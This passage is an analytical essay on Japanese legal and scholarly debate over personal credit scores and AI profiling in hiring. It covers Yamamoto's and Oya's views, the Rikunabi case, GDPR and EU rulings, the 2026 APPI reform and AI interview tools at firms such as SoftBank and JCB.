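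He then complains that the services are black boxes. LINE told users that it looked at how they used its services and answered its questions, but not at the content of their messages. It gave hardly any further detail. Yamamoto finds four problems with such secrecy.

The first problem is that more than one person may use the same ID. If a teenager shops on a parent's account, the purchases may count towards the parent's score, and the parent cannot check. This looks like the easiest of the four problems to fix. A company could show users the actions recorded under their ID and let them dispute some, without revealing how much any action counts.

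Yamamoto's next concern is conformity. People who don't know what affects their score may avoid certain behaviour to be safe, or follow conventional morals and the company's recommendations. He thinks society would lose freedom, diversity and vitality as a result. He gives no evidence that Japanese users had begun to behave this way. Two months earlier, in his handout for the Consumer Commission, he had listed people's internalising of norms among the positive effects of scoring, under the heading of a safer society. The two views are compatible because a norm against cheating buyers differs from a norm against having odd friends, but a score may well encourage both.

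His third problem is discrimination. A model can absorb past discrimination from skewed data or from direct use of a trait such as sex. Even if the company leaves that trait out, the model may use a proxy variable, neutral-looking data that stands in for it.

Suppose a lender deletes sex from its data but keeps gaps in employment. It receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. A hundred of the men have a gap of a year or more, mostly because of illness or unemployment, and 400 of the women do, mostly because they were raising children. Among applicants without a gap, 4% fail to repay. The rate is the same for women with a gap, but it is 10% for men with a gap. Without data on sex, the software finds 26 defaults among the 500 people with gaps, a rate of 5.2%, and lowers all their scores. If the lender then refuses everyone with a gap, it turns away 40% of the women and only 10% of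 the men, although the women it refuses are as likely to repay as the people it accepts. Deleting sex from the data doesn't protect these women, and it prevents the software from detecting that their gaps don't raise their risk of default.

The last problem Yamamoto raises is a virtual slum, which he expects to form and trap X if more and more businesses use the same secret score.

He concedes that companies cannot simply publish everything, because the data and the algorithm keep changing as results come in, and the algorithm may be protected intellectual property. Users who fully understood a score would also adjust their behaviour to it, which would make its predictions worse. This is a bigger problem for some inputs than for others. Someone who pays bills on time to raise a score has still paid the bills, but messaging old friends for the same reason only makes the data less useful for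 prediction.

Telling people how to raise their scores would help with the fourth problem but could make the second worse, because they would know exactly what to conform to. Yamamoto does not discuss this difficulty, but Sesame Credit, the Chinese score he uses as his comparison, is an example of it. Sesame Credit belongs to the Alibaba group and scores people out of 950, using purchases, social media and assets. Its app suggests ways to improve, such as paying utility bills promptly, helping other people and registering one's car. Users know roughly how to raise their scores, and they have a reason to hand over more data and to behave as the company thinks they should.

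### Oya's defence of scores

That account of the hints comes from *個人信用スコアの社会的意義* (2019) ("The social significance of personal credit scores") by Takehiro Oya, another law professor at Keio University, who views scoring far more favourably. Oya points out that people already submit to assessment whenever they apply for a credit card, buy a phone in instalments or take out life insurance. They may dislike it, but that is a poor reason to condemn a social institution.

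Oya's main argument is that justice requires treating unlike cases differently, as well as treating like cases alike. He writes that libraries and hospitals in China used to demand deposits from everybody because they could not tell who would return a book or pay a bill. Honest people had to pay deposits because others were dishonest, and those who couldn't afford one had difficulty seeing a doctor at all. The arrangement could even encourage cheating, since a person whom nobody trusts anyway has less to lose by it. Oya therefore considers the old system discriminatory and argues that a score that lets honest people skip the deposit removes an injustice.

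Oya trusts competition to deal with irrational prejudice. A company that picked its staff by blood type or star sign would waste talent and fall behind its rivals. Similarly, in the example of the employment gaps, another lender could make money from the 400 women once it noticed how well they repay. But Oya admits that competition fails when prejudice is profitable. Past injustice has left Black Americans with lower incomes on average, so a bank that refuses them mortgages may be acting rationally, and every other bank has the same incentive. If the law forbids banks to use race, they can use postcodes as a proxy, because American neighbourhoods are so segregated. He therefore accepts public limits on the use of suspect traits, with outside auditors who check for discrimination and keep the method confidential.

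Such an audit would resolve most of Yamamoto's worry about gaming. But it would do little for X, who needs to know what to improve and would learn only that the system had treated women and men alike. Oya also holds that society and the government are responsible for people who have low scores through no fault of their own, such as those whose disabilities prevent them from earning, and that businesses may still treat these people according to their scores.

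Oya thinks the gravest danger is a single score run by the state, because people can hardly leave a state the way they can leave a company, and the state also has the power to enforce its demands. He uses the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's phrase "digital Leninism" for a government that decides what its citizens ought to want and steers them towards it.

Oya and Yamamoto differ mainly over the intermediate case, in which private scores from one field are used in another. Oya defends scores on the basis that separate businesses use them with their own customers, and that people can choose a rival score or have none. Under those conditions, someone with a poor LINE Score pays more for a loan from LINE but suffers no further harm. Yamamoto's fourth problem arises when other businesses adopt the score, even if no government is involved.

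Oya's principle of justice also weakens when a score is used outside lending. Two people may be alike as borrowers but very different as tenants or translators, so a score that treats like cases alike in lending may not do so elsewhere. His own example, Sesame Credit, is already used this way. He says hotels, landlords, hospitals and even foreign visa offices accept it. He regards this as a convenience for honest people and notes that Tencent, another Chinese technology group, offers a rival score. But that score is little use to a tenant whose landlord looks only at Sesame Credit.

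Oya illustrates exclusion by the state with Jean Valjean, the released convict in *Les Misérables*, whom every inn in town turns away because the authorities have circulated his record. Yamamoto could use the same scene, because Valjean is shut out by all the innkeepers having the same information, and he would fare no better if a company had supplied it.

### How far Japanese scores spread

Some data did move between fields. In December 2017 J.Score and Yahoo agreed that, with the customer's consent, J.Score would use records from Yahoo's shopping and auction sites to help set loan terms from about spring 2018. They also agreed to consider sending data from J.Score to Yahoo, according to Yahoo Japan's *J.ScoreとYahoo! JAPANの業務提携契約の締結に関するお知らせ* (2017) ("Notice of a business partnership between J.Score and Yahoo! JAPAN").

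Yahoo's own score went further by summarizing users' conduct in one part of life, such as shopping, and selling the summary to companies that arranged work. Yahoo presented this purely as a benefit to good users, but if a marketplace offers jobs to high scorers first, other freelancers get those jobs later or not at all, and they may never suspect that a score was involved. Of the three services, this one came closest to what Yamamoto feared, though it required the user's consent. The evidence comes from Yahoo's description of its trials, which does not give the number of freelancers affected.

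LINE Score seems to have spread much less. After a year, its partner companies were mostly offering discounts on services such as car sharing, air-conditioner cleaning and English lessons, and LINE Credit was still preparing to let other services use the score itself. None of the companies' announcements describes a landlord, or an employer filling a permanent job, rejecting someone over a score, though companies have little reason to publicize such rejections. In 2022 Free Malaysia Today wrote that credit scores had yet to take off in Japan.

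The hypothesis of 340 to 540 million people in virtual slums, which Irikura's feature reported in 2019, comes from Deloitte Tohmatsu, not Yamamoto, and assumes that scoring spreads far more widely than this.

The Japanese market has shrunk since 2019, which also bears on Oya's argument. J.Score and Yahoo's score no longer exist. LINE Credit took over J.Score's lending business and now belongs to the same group as Yahoo Japan. People who dislike their LINE Score can still go to an ordinary lender, but they have fewer rival scores to try.

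## The rules Yamamoto proposed and the rules Japan adopted

In February 2019, five months before the Rikunabi story broke, Yamamoto used his memo for a government panel to propose four ways of applying the APPI to profiling. All four were interpretations of the Act as it then stood, so regulators and courts could have adopted them without new legislation. They rely on one category in the Act, special care-required personal information, which covers sensitive data such as race, creed, medical history and criminal record. A company generally needs a person's consent before acquiring it.

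1. A company has to announce what it uses personal information for. If it uses the information to predict something sensitive, such as depression, it should have to announce that too.
2. A confident prediction of sensitive data arguably counts as acquiring those data, so the company needs consent first.
3. A company should make sure that the information it uses for profiling is accurate and up to date, and people should be able to have errors corrected quickly.
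4. A credit score, or any other profiling result that could lead to unfair discrimination if it got around, is itself special care-required personal information. The company therefore needs consent to pass it on.

He added, more tentatively, that systematically collecting people's social media posts for profiling might violate the Act's ban on obtaining information by "improper means."

Yamamoto expected the duty to announce to work as an opt-out. If a shop predicted depression from purchase records without announcing it, it would be exceeding its stated purposes, and customers could demand that it stop. But once a company has announced the prediction, customers who object can only go elsewhere, which is hard for an applicant like X, who badly wants to work at Y.

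The duty of accuracy also has a limit. X could have a wrong graduation date corrected, but a prediction that X will do the job badly is not a statement of fact that X could disprove before being hired.

### Is inferring the same as acquiring?

The proposal on predicting sensitive data is the most disputed. A company is not allowed to collect an applicant's political beliefs without consent, but it could infer them from the applicant's "likes", and Yamamoto wanted to close this loophole.

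Yamamoto's memo quotes two scholars on his reading that creating sensitive data by profiling counts as "acquisition". Katsuya Uga, a leading authority on administrative and information law, wrote in 2018 that this was an important question of interpretation, and left it open. Shizuo Fujiwara, who generally thinks it does not count, said in 2016 that Yamamoto's reading was difficult in most cases but deserved a hearing. He added that it may be better not to rule the reading out where a person's creed is concerned.

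Yamamoto also had a precedent in broadcasting. Guidelines from 2017 tell companies that handle people's viewing histories to take care not to infer sensitive data from them. He calls this rule Japan's first regulation of profiling.

One difficulty is deciding how reliable a prediction must be to count as acquiring medical data. Suppose one system labels 100 applicants as depressed and is right about 90 of them, while another labels 100 and is right about 55. The first looks much more like acquiring medical data, so it would need consent. The second might not need consent, even though it wrongly labels 45 people and the first only 10. Yamamoto argues from the *After the Banquet* case that a prediction may invade privacy if people take it for fact. That argument would cover some of the 45, but they would have to sue.

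Yamamoto's reading has not prevailed. The lawyer Koichi Shiraishi (2026), in *労働者の採用選考に伴う個人情報の取扱い* ("Handling personal information in hiring"), gives the usual view that generating information is separate from acquiring it, so the APPI does not require consent. Takano, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Utilization of AI Profiling in Talent Evaluation*, trace the opposing view to remarks Yamamoto made at a PPC hearing and say it has too little support. They add that the current law cannot fully deal with inferred data. A legislature can settle the question more directly, as California did in 2018 when it included inferences in its definition of personal information.

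### Would consent have stopped the Rikunabi scores?

The proposal on passing scores to others seems to fit the Rikunabi case well, but it would have changed less than one might expect. The APPI names some kinds of sensitive data and lets the government add others by order. Scores are not on the list, so a court might well refuse to add them by interpretation.

Recruit Career already needed students' consent to give employers the scores when it matched students by name, so a court that accepted Yamamoto's reading and applied it to job-offer decline rates would not have added that requirement. The reading would have closed an exception that lets companies pass on ordinary personal data unless people object, but Recruit Career was relying on consent instead.

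Reading the scores as sensitive data would have made more difference to the earlier cookie method, because the clients knew whose scores they were receiving and so would have needed the students' consent to acquire them.

Even then, the students would have needed to know what they were agreeing to. In its privacy policy, Recruit Career promised in brackets that companies would not use the information for selection. Shiraishi quotes this clause and thinks students could not have gathered from it that employers would see a decline score. Yamamoto's proposed duty to announce sensitive profiling would have filled this gap if a decline rate counted as sensitive. Recruit Career would have had to write that it predicted who was likely to turn down an offer, and some students would surely have objected.

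The labour ministry went further than any of the four proposals. In notices from September and December 2019, which Shiraishi quotes, it told recruitment intermediaries not to supply employers with such information without students' knowledge before a hiring decision. It said that consent did not automatically solve the problem, because such a service weakens students' position and may discourage them from looking for jobs freely. The ministry also asked employers not to buy this information, since applicants find it hard to refuse consent. Yamamoto's readings would mostly have given students more control over the score, whereas the ministry objected to selling it at all.

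### Contesting a score, and the European model

Yamamoto's other remedies went beyond the APPI. He told Irikura in 2019 that the most important principles were transparency and accountability. Transparency means telling people in advance why a company is using AI, which data it uses, how much each item counts and how widely the results will be shared. Accountability means explaining how the system reached a result and who is responsible for acting on it. People could then contest the result and show where their data double was wrong. Asking companies to disclose how much each item counts goes rather far, given the limits on disclosure that he conceded at about the same time in his article on credit scores.

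He also wanted society to put some data off limits, even if they improve predictions. In his slides on AI and the constitution, he calls this information that one "must not look at". Suppose a lender has 40 defaults per 1,000 loans when it uses family medical histories and 50 when it doesn't. If the histories are barred, the lender may charge other borrowers higher interest to cover the ten extra defaults. Yamamoto thinks a society may reasonably accept that.

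He similarly warned against "More Data," telling Irikura that collecting more data to improve accuracy makes black-box systems more opaque and increases the danger to privacy. Cameras everywhere might identify some terrorists earlier, but he thinks people should decide openly whether that is worth the loss of privacy.

Yamamoto later developed these ideas for information banks, companies that manage people's data and decide on their behalf who may use it. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *第19回検討会における主な意見（プロファイリング）* ("Main opinions at the 19th meeting: profiling"), he proposed a category of "special-care profiling", which covers predictions of illness, political belief, creditworthiness and suitability for a job. When a member asked about its scope, he said he meant it to be wider than the APPI's category of sensitive data. This seems better than his 2019 reading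 because it regulates the prediction itself without stretching an existing list.

Yamamoto's main model for procedure is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. He explains in his memo that this includes the automatic refusal of an online loan application and electronic recruitment without human involvement. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Companies must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

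In his article for the Keidanren magazine, Yamamoto interprets this as a European judgment that fairness and transparency are worth some loss of accuracy. He also mentions two American laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by traits such as race and sex, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act sets procedures for using credit reports.

The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened the European model in two cases on credit scores. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the borrower could not get an explanation, because the lender does not know how the score was calculated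 and the bureau would not have to say.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used their data. Giving the customer a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that invokes trade secrecy must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

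This is almost what X wanted from Y. If Y's software alone had rejected X in Europe, Y could not have refused X's request just by calling its algorithm a trade secret. Y could still avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter make a real decision. Japanese employers have an easier defence because, as Takano and colleagues note, the Tokyo High Court recognised in 1975 that employers need not disclose their reasons for hiring decisions.

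### What became law in Japan

Shiraishi writes that the Rikunabi case greatly influenced later amendments to the APPI and the Employment Security Act. The 2020 APPI amendments addressed the cookie method by requiring a company that provides data to confirm that people have consented if it expects the recipient to link the data to them. They also forbade using personal information in ways that may encourage illegal or unjust acts. The PPC's guidelines give the example of an employer that uses applicants' data to discriminate illegally by sex or nationality. The amendments also made it easier for people to demand that a company stop using their data.

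The guidelines also come close to Yamamoto's proposal on announcing profiling. A company that analyses people's behaviour or interests must describe its purpose well enough for them to foresee what it will do. For instance, an employer that analyses applicants' online activity should disclose both the analysis and its use in hiring decisions. The requirement covers more than sensitive profiling, but applicants still do not learn which activities count against them.

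Changes to the Employment Security Act in 2022 require employers as well as job sites to make clear why they collect applicants' data. Under the Act's guidelines, consent must be specific and freely given, and companies may not make applicants agree to unnecessary uses of their data as a condition of recruitment.

The guidelines also restrict what employers may collect, including information on creed and social movements. The APPI lets a company gather sensitive facts that people have posted about themselves, but under these guidelines an employer may do so only if it has stated its purpose and the facts are essential for the job. Y would therefore have had difficulty justifying a record of X's link to a civic activist. It is less clear whether the guidelines apply if software only infers X's politics, and X would still have to find out what Y had done.

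The AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, does little for someone in X's position. It sets up a government headquarters for AI strategy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies. Takano and colleagues describe it as a framework of government responsibilities whose effects on businesses were still unclear in January 2026. For lenders, the Financial Services Agency published a discussion paper in March 2025 that covers explainability and biased loan approvals. In *Legal Risk Management and Governance Framework for the Use of AI*, Fukuoka and Toshiyuki Yamamoto (2025) note that financial companies face no express legal requirements on how to govern AI.

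Parliament passed the latest APPI reform on 10 July 2026. According to Masayuki Watanabe's guide *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* ("The 2026 reform of the APPI", 2026), the government promulgated it on 17 July and must bring most of it into force within two years, with some parts starting on 17 January 2027. The guide has chapters on biometric data, children and penalties, but none on profiling. Yet the PPC's summary of hearings from December 2024 shows that it had listed the evaluation and selection of people among the main risks to address. Yamamoto was one of the eight experts who sent opinions during the review.

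The reform introduces a surcharge, the first financial penalty of its kind under the APPI. Hirokazu Yoshida (2026), a security specialist at CloudNative, explains in *改正個人情報保護法に備える* ("Preparing for the revised APPI") that it covers four kinds of violation, including improper use and unlawful transfers to others. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) ("Professor Katsuya Uga on the 2026 APPI reform"), Uga welcomes stronger enforcement but regrets how narrow the surcharge is. It applies only to large or serious cases in which the company failed to take reasonable care, and it takes away no more than the illegal gain.

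In the Rikunabi case, if regulators divided Recruit Career's revenue from the scores equally among the students, its illegal gain from the 7,983 who had not given the necessary consent would be about 14 million yen, a small sum for a company of Recruit's size.

Uga also regrets that business opposition kept lawsuits by consumer groups out of the reform. The PPC has only about 240 staff and cannot catch every violation. Group lawsuits could have been particularly useful against secret scoring, since the people affected rarely know enough to sue for themselves.

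The reform goes against Yamamoto's advice on data in one respect, because it lets companies acquire and share even medical histories without consent to produce statistics, including for AI development. Watanabe's newsletter on the debates calls this exception the main point of contention in parliament. Uga defends its purpose on the grounds that developers who gather data from the web can hardly filter out every sensitive fact or ask everyone for permission. The exception should help companies find patterns in many people's data, but it does not cover scoring a particular applicant, because that is not producing statistics. The PPC is still working on the detailed rules. In August 2026 it published a draft list of the matters to settle, according to the e-Gov Data Portal's *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026) ("Overview of matters for orders and rules").

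| Yamamoto's proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Announce sensitive profiling | Guidance: the PPC applies the binding duty to state purposes to profiling |
| Get consent before inferring sensitive data | No such rule |
| Keep inputs accurate and correctable | General APPI provisions, which predate his proposal |
| Treat scores as sensitive data | No such rule |
| Explain results and let people contest them | No general right |
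| Put some data off limits | Partly, through guidelines on what employers may collect |
| Resist "More Data" | The 2026 reform makes it easier to collect data for AI development |

### AI interviews and applicant scoring

Large Japanese employers now use the kind of software Yamamoto imagined in 2017, though usually with a person involved. Takano and colleagues report that SoftBank has used AI to assess application forms since 2017 and video interviews since 2020. Applicants who meet the system's standard move to the next stage, and recruiters check the rest before rejecting anyone. The convenience store chain Lawson announced AI interviews of 30 to 50 minutes for graduates joining in April 2026, with questions based on each person's application form.

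SoftBank has recruiters review the applications its system would reject, which are the ones Yamamoto would want a human to check. The value of this review depends on how careful it is. If recruiters already know that the system rejected someone, they may simply agree with it.

Keidanren reports that the credit card company JCB replaced early interviews by ordinary staff with HireVue, a video interview platform, for students graduating in 2026. The software rates traits such as initiative and willingness to learn on a five-point scale and ranks the candidates, but recruiters make the final decision. JCB saved about 900 hours of staff time, which let it organise more meetings between students and employees. It also received more applications from students outside the big cities, who could record their answers whenever and wherever they liked.

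Some JCB staff worried about unfair selection, so the company compared the system's choices among internship participants with those of human interviewers and found no large difference. It still checks regularly for bias. The comparison suggests that switching to software changed the selections little, but if the interviewers were prejudiced, the software might well share their prejudice. JCB also plans to revise its criteria using the scores of successful employees and of students with job offers. Those scores again leave out the people it rejected.

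Takano and colleagues make a broader case for such tools. Japan's workforce is ageing, its labour productivity per worker ranked 29th of 38 OECD countries in 2024, and better matching could put people in jobs that suit them. They also argue that a company can measure and control bias in software, and might use explainable AI to give applicants useful feedback. Such feedback would answer much of X's complaint, but employers are not required to give it.

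Other services are closer to what Yamamoto feared. Shiraishi describes software that scores applicants using a company's past hiring decisions, and agencies that look for applicants' anonymous social media accounts. An agency may attribute a stranger's posts to an applicant, who then has no chance to deny writing them. Shiraishi advises employers to get consent before such a search.

CIC, an officially designated credit bureau, began calculating scores from people's credit records in November 2024, according to Takano and colleagues. These scores could have a wider effect than LINE's score if many lenders came to rely on them.

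Yamamoto is now working on hiring technology with a group at Keio University's X Dignity Center. According to Keio University's *Dignity and AI in Employment and Labor*, the members will examine what dignity means at work, compare different countries' laws, and then make recommendations on hiring technology and personal data. Shiraishi is a member, as are the chair and vice-chair of the People Analytics & HR Technology Association, so people who promote these tools will help write the recommendations.
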